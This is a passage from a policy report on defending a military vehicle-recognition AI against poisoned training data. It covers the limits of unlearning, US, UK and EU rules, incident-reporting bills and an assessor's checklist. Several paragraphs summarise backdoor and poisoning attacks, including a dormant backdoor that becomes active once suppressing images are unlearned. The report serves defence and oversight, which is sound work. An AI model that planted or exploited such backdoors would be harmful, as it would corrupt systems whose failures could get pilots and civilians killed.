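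There is little evidence that unlearning reliably removes poison. *Position* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour, across several kinds of attack and model, even though every example marked for removal was poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of false labels to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

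In practice the owner seldom has a complete list of the poisoned data, which undermines retraining too. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poisoned data investigators miss will put the backdoor into the new model. If investigators find 2,500 of 2,800 false images, 300 will remain, more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in the language models described earlier.

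Schoepf and Foster designed an unlearning method for this situation that works from a partial list of the poisoned data. It reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. For the recogniser, however, a loss of 1.41% could still hide complete failure on air-defence vehicles. *Delta-Influence* (2024) takes a complementary approach, using influence estimates to find more of the poisoned data before trying to remove it.

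Unlearning can also set off an attack. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant because other training images suppress it. Once the model's owner unlearns those images at the attacker's request, the backdoor becomes active. In tests on two small image datasets, this worked with several unlearning methods. Retraining without the suppressing images might well have the same effect, since unlearning is meant to imitate such retraining. If a supplier withdraws its images, the force should therefore test the resulting model as thoroughly as a new one.

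The NSA and its partners also suggest adding enough clean data during training to "outnumber" the poison so that the model "forgets" it. The experiments described earlier give little support for this, since extra clean data made little difference in one and strengthened a backdoor in another.

The recogniser's owner should restore R4 and retrain. Unlearning makes more sense as a temporary measure for a large model that the force cannot retrain or replace quickly, as long as the force does not use the model for important decisions until it has passed fresh tests.

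### Working while the data is in doubt

A unit in combat can't always wait for an investigation. Merchant crews near Hormuz face a version of this problem. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation and that jamming affects up to 1,000 ships a day. Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing, because the receiver loses its position instead of showing a false one, but crews can fall back on traditional navigation in both cases.

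The force should decide in advance what each system may still do when its data is suspect.

| What is in doubt | What can continue | What should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Flying by inertial unit, landmarks and map | Passing coordinates to weapons without a second fix |
| Recogniser | Showing operators the pictures without labels | Proposing targets |
| Document store | Answering from signed documents older than the first suspected entry | Using recent additions that nobody has confirmed |
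| Users' corrections | Running the last approved model | Retraining |

Removing the recogniser's label makes the operator look at the vehicle. A small warning light is not enough, because people under pressure tend to trust a confident answer. Units also need to practise identifying vehicles without the labels, since an operator who has relied on them for a year may have become slow at it.

Falling back makes a force less effective, and an enemy may try to provoke it for that reason. Analysts told Bloomberg that the fake tanker may have been meant to make ship monitoring harder, and it could do that even though experts exposed it within a day or so. If one crude forgery makes a force switch off an uncompromised recogniser for a week, the enemy has slowed identification for that week with almost no effort. The force should therefore restrict only the feeds and functions that the evidence casts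 doubt on, and set a time for reviewing each restriction.

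## What laws and contracts require, and how to judge compliance

Most of the protections described so far are only recommended. The recogniser's owner could ignore all ten practices in the joint guidance of May 2025 without breaking a rule. A protection becomes compulsory when a defence ministry is required by law to apply it, when the ministry orders its own staff to apply it, or when a supplier is required to by contract. A labelling firm whose contract covers only price and delivery dates has no duty to record who labelled which image, whatever the ministry's policy.

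### Two sections of US law

Two sections of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy, deal directly with AI security. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* requires a department-wide policy for the AI the Pentagon uses, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* requires a security framework for the AI it buys. Both became law on 18 December 2025.

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
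|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, then its AI contractors |
| Poisoning | Not listed by name, though "supply chain attacks" are | Listed as a supply-chain risk |
| Tampering | Model tampering, "corruption and unauthorized manipulation" | Adversarial tampering with AI systems |
| Insiders | Not listed | Risks from the Pentagon's own workforce |
| Theft and leaks | Data leakage, and copying a model by querying it | Unintended exposure or theft of systems or data |
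| Deadlines | Policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August | Status update by 16 June 2026, but no date for the framework |

Poisoned data is surely a form of corruption, so a sensible policy under section 1512 would cover it. But an official who worked only from the section's list of named threats could leave it out. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a Congressional Research Service summary for members of Congress, attributes data poisoning and counterfeit parts to section 1512, but those words are in section 1513.

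Section 1513 covers the whole system and its components: source code, trained parameters, methods, the data used in development, and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy. For the recogniser, this includes the images, the labels and very probably the split file. It is less clear whether the section covers operational data. The definition includes components involved in deployment, which could include a planning assistant's document store, but the only data it lists is development data.

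The definition of a contractor leaves a larger gap, because it covers only those who develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. Labeller 208's employer has an agreement only with another contractor, so the framework would bind it only if that contractor passed the duty on. The clause on insiders does not clearly cover labeller 208 either, because it concerns the Pentagon's workforce.

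Congress also wants the framework to give priority to the "most highly capable" AI systems, with the strictest rules similar to those for national security systems. That priority makes sense for preventing theft, since a rival gains most by stealing the best model. It makes less sense for preventing tampering, because the recogniser is a small model by current standards but a backdoor in it could get pilots killed. In the same section, Congress asks for security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, and the Pentagon should use that test to decide how much security the recogniser needs.

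### How the rules would reach a contractor

Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to amend the Pentagon's contracting rules, known as DFARS, or take similar action, and to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). This requirement does not bind companies directly, but a contractor must comply once the resulting clause is in its contract.

The AI rules could take years to reach contracts. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would reach contracts in late 2031.

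CMMC checks how contractors protect unclassified but sensitive government information. At its middle level, a contractor must meet 110 requirements from NIST, the US standards agency, including rules on passwords, access and logging. A senior official must affirm compliance each year, and a knowingly false statement can lead to a lawsuit for defrauding the government.

Those 110 requirements were written to keep information confidential. A labelling firm could meet every one and still deliver data in which 2,800 air-defence vehicles are labelled "lorry", because none of the requirements involves checking that labels are correct. A CMMC certificate is therefore fair evidence that a firm protects data from disclosure, but very weak evidence that the data has not been poisoned. The scheme also does not cover classified networks, so the Secret satellite images would fall under other rules. If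 the Pentagon extends CMMC to AI contractors without adding checks on data quality and provenance, it will meet the letter of section 1513 without addressing poisoning, the threat that distinguishes AI from other software.

### What the Pentagon has issued since

Neither the section 1512 policy nor the section 1513 framework appears to be public. The Pentagon may have issued either one internally, and may have sent Congress its reports without publishing them. Two Washington Examiner opinion articles mention the deadlines but do not settle whether it did. *Binders won't stop bullets* notes that the June date for the status update had passed, and *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, from early August, describes the section 1512 report as still owed.

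The department's guidance on writing software with AI's help took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In October, the Pentagon's contracting office sent buyers a memo on the president's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Neither document is the policy that section 1512 calls for.

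Two other sections of the same act bear on data. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* requires the Pentagon to assess all its major AI systems under a standard framework, and to set up a team for this by 1 June 2026. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warns that the Pentagon may pay less attention to safety in these assessments than the text suggests, though it thinks the Pentagon and Congress broadly agree on cybersecurity. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from certain countries, including China and Russia, unless the Secretary grants a waiver. To apply that ban to a supplier's fine-tuned model, an official must find out which model the supplier started from, so enforcement depends on lineage records like those in an AI bill of materials.

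On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, the certification scheme that section 1513 relies on. That phase would have widened checks by outside assessors from 10 November. Singsit (2026), in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, attributes the suspension to concern about the burden on small firms. Phase I self-assessments continue, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). The Pentagon spent September reading contractors' many suggestions (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). By late October its task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

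### Bills on reporting incidents

Contractors must report a cyber incident that affects sensitive defence information on their networks within 72 hours. An intruder who swaps training data labels on a contractor's server would trigger that duty. But if a bribed labeller enters false labels through a valid account, the firm could argue that this is a staff problem, not a cyber incident.

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would remove that ambiguity for some suppliers by explicitly listing poisoned data. In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a narrower bill on insider threats (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The House Armed Services Committee included an AI incident reporting programme in a draft of the next defence act. Both Pentagon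 and contractor staff could use the programme, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. PYMNTS describes a civilian bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran.

| Proposal | Who would report | What, and how soon | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand bill | Suppliers of frontier models to the Pentagon | Poisoned training, fine-tuning or retrieval data in 72 hours; backdoors and other serious flaws in seven days | Senate Armed Services Committee, June |
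| Banks–Gillibrand bill | AI contractors with Pentagon deals of $100 million or more | Incidents such as stolen parameters in 72 hours; serious vulnerabilities in seven days | Proposed in October |
| House draft, section 1501 | Pentagon and contractor staff | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Subcommittee draft of the fiscal 2027 act |
| Moran bill | AI companies | Certain dangerous incidents, to the Commerce Department in seven days | Introduced in the House |

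None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's bill on tracking AI incidents, is also pending. In June a member of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) submitted an amendment that would offer AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats. If any of these proposals passes, it will most likely be as part of the annual defence act, because Congress treats that as a bill it must pass. The 8 December text of the act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot programme for automated data-security tools in AI systems. Such tools usually look for sensitive data that too many people can access, so they would help more against leaks than against poisoning.

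The Gillibrand bill is the most useful of these for data security. A report would have to state whether anyone had altered or poisoned the training data. The Pentagon would have seven days to tell Congress, and would pass the report to the NSA's AI security centre, which could look for the same attack elsewhere. The bill allows seven days to report a backdoor, but only 72 hours to report poisoned data or an altered model file. This could cause arguments, because a contractor who finds a backdoor often can't tell at first how it got there, and might choose the longer deadline.

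The reporting duty would not cover the vehicle recogniser either, because a model that only names vehicles is not a frontier model and its labelling firm would not have a $100 million contract. Another part of the Gillibrand bill would cover it, by requiring AI that recommends targets for lethal operations to have realistic testing, logs that investigators can use, and written approval from a very senior official before deployment.

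### British, NATO and EU rules

Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It is an internal directive, not a statute, and binds the ministry's staff, who must hold suppliers to the same level of confidence. The first example on its list of systems in scope is software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures.

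It is much more specific about data than the American sections, neither of which mentions provenance. Among its requirements:

- Staff must assure and record provenance from collection until the AI takes in the data, including data from third parties.
- They must keep training, test and verification data separate, with a separate team using the verification data.
- They must control versions of any data that influences the output as carefully as they control the AI.
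- They must analyse the risk of poisoning as early as practicable.
- A model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification, and staff must consider whether combining the data raises it.

The last rule settles how to treat a system's parameters, which the advice from the NSA and its partners does not cover, although it does cover the system's output. The directive also says that training data may need to over-represent rare classes, which would help with the air-defence vehicle.

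The directive also has weaknesses. It does not require hashes, signatures or any other specific method, so two projects could both claim to "assure" provenance, one with a signed ledger and the other with a spreadsheet. Projects that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after a risk assessment. The heads of the ministry's main organisations must submit a statement every year, backed by auditable evidence, but the statement is about ethics, so a reviewer looking for bias or unclear responsibility may never open the provenance records.

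NATO provides less guidance here. Its labelling standards, described earlier, specify how members should mark data, and its principles for responsible AI call for traceability and reliability only in general terms. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. If the standard covers data provenance and members adopt it, the recogniser's owner would have a firmer basis than the ally's reputation for judging the 250,000 images.

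The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document the origin of their data and guard against data poisoning, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a vehicle recogniser to both an army and a border police force may have to meet those requirements for the civilian version. The defence buyer can ask for the documents from the civilian version, though they will not describe any military data added later.

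### Speed against security

Section 1513 requires the Secretary to "weigh the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits, and to make the trade-offs transparent. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, at the Institute for Law & AI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of which are meant to speed up adoption.

People who favour speed argue that delays also cause deaths. If the recogniser arrives a year late, pilots spend that year without it, and an enemy with fewer rules may deploy its own first. Certification costs a small labelling firm proportionally more than a large contractor, so strict rules may leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, the president rejected the idea that security requires licences for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner.

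The October bill from Senators Gillibrand and Banks would require the largest suppliers to confirm every 90 days that their security information is still accurate. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", which could be catastrophic, and Banks said that adversaries are working just as quickly to steal the technology and exploit any weak link. *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes section 1513.

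A simple comparison shows what the two sides would need to agree on. Suppose a control costs C and delays a system by t months, each month of delay does harm D, and the control lowers the chance of a successful attack from p₀ to p₁. If an attack would do harm H, the control is worth having when

(p₀ − p₁)H > C + tD

If a successful attack would do as much harm as 100 months of delay and C is small, a control that takes one month is worth adopting only if it lowers the chance of attack by more than one percentage point, and one that takes six months only if it lowers it by more than six. Few cases involving military systems are public, so nobody has a good estimate of p₀ for them, and the choice rests largely on judgement.

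The dispute matters less for the recogniser than this suggests, because the most useful checks are quick. Hashing the dataset takes about 35 minutes. Inspecting every air-defence image and reviewing the filter's false alarms would take about 354 hours, or under two weeks for five people. Certification by an outside body, separate networks and two sets of models take months. A government that wants speed could reasonably delay some of those for a low-risk system, but it would save very little time by skipping the label checks.

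### What auditors have found

Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the Pentagon paused CMMC partly because firms were struggling to meet standards that already applied. The Pentagon's inspector general had already reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls. Failures included weak passwords and access that did not match people's duties.

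The inspector general's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* (2020) found similar problems in AI projects. Military organisations and contractors did not consistently enforce strong passwords, look for unusual activity or scan their networks for vulnerabilities, although these controls were already required. The audit is old and focused more on ordinary cybersecurity than on whether training data was sound. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI.

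Self-assessment often misses this kind of failure, because a firm that has misunderstood a control will usually report that it has applied it. Suspending the wider outside checks makes such failures more likely to go unnoticed, and the Pentagon should weigh this against the money that small firms save.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor learns little from a policy document, because policies are quick to write. Assessors get better evidence by watching a control operate on examples they have chosen. The assessor should not report to a manager whose schedule depends on the result.

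If the assessor picks n images at random and finds a complete provenance record for every one, there is 95% confidence that the share of images lacking a complete record is below roughly 3/n. Checking 300 images therefore supports a claim that fewer than 1% lack a complete record. But a random 300 from the recogniser's whole dataset would include only about three air-defence vehicles, so the assessor should draw a separate 300 from that class.

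A control that has never blocked anything is also suspect. Websites re-save images, which changes their hashes, and staff forget to renew permissions, so working controls occasionally block something. If the hash check has run for a year without a mismatch, somebody may have switched it off. The assessor can test this by changing a label in an isolated copy and starting a training run.

The table applies this to the recogniser.

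| Protection | Ask for | Good evidence | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sources | The file on the web collector's last delivery | Origins, a grade with reasons, and a list of rejected images | The force has accepted every delivery in full |
| Provenance | Records for 300 air-defence images the assessor picks | Each leads back to a camera and a labeller, and forward to a model | All the entries date from the week before the visit |
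| Integrity | A training run on the copy with one changed label | The program stops before training | Staff recompute the root and carry on |
| Classification | The decision on the finished model's level | An authorised official's reasons, updated since the data last changed | The images have a marking and the model has none |
| Access | A request for drone positions from a labeller's test account | A refusal, and a matching log entry | Several people share one account |
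| Detection | Scores for each vehicle type, and results of the last planted-image exercise | Some planted images missed, and a record of what the team changed | One overall accuracy figure |
| Recovery | R4 restored on a spare machine | A model that matches its signed hash, within the promised time | Nobody has ever tried it |

A supplier may refuse some of these requests because it considers its training data a trade secret. The UK Ministry of Defence tells its buyers to consider access to data and algorithms when they write the contract. In the United States, the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would create a presumption that the government has broad rights in whatever a contractor delivers, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, opposes the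 change. If it passes, it will help an assessor only where the contract lists the dataset and its records as deliverables. The force should settle which data and records the supplier must deliver before it signs, when it has more leverage.
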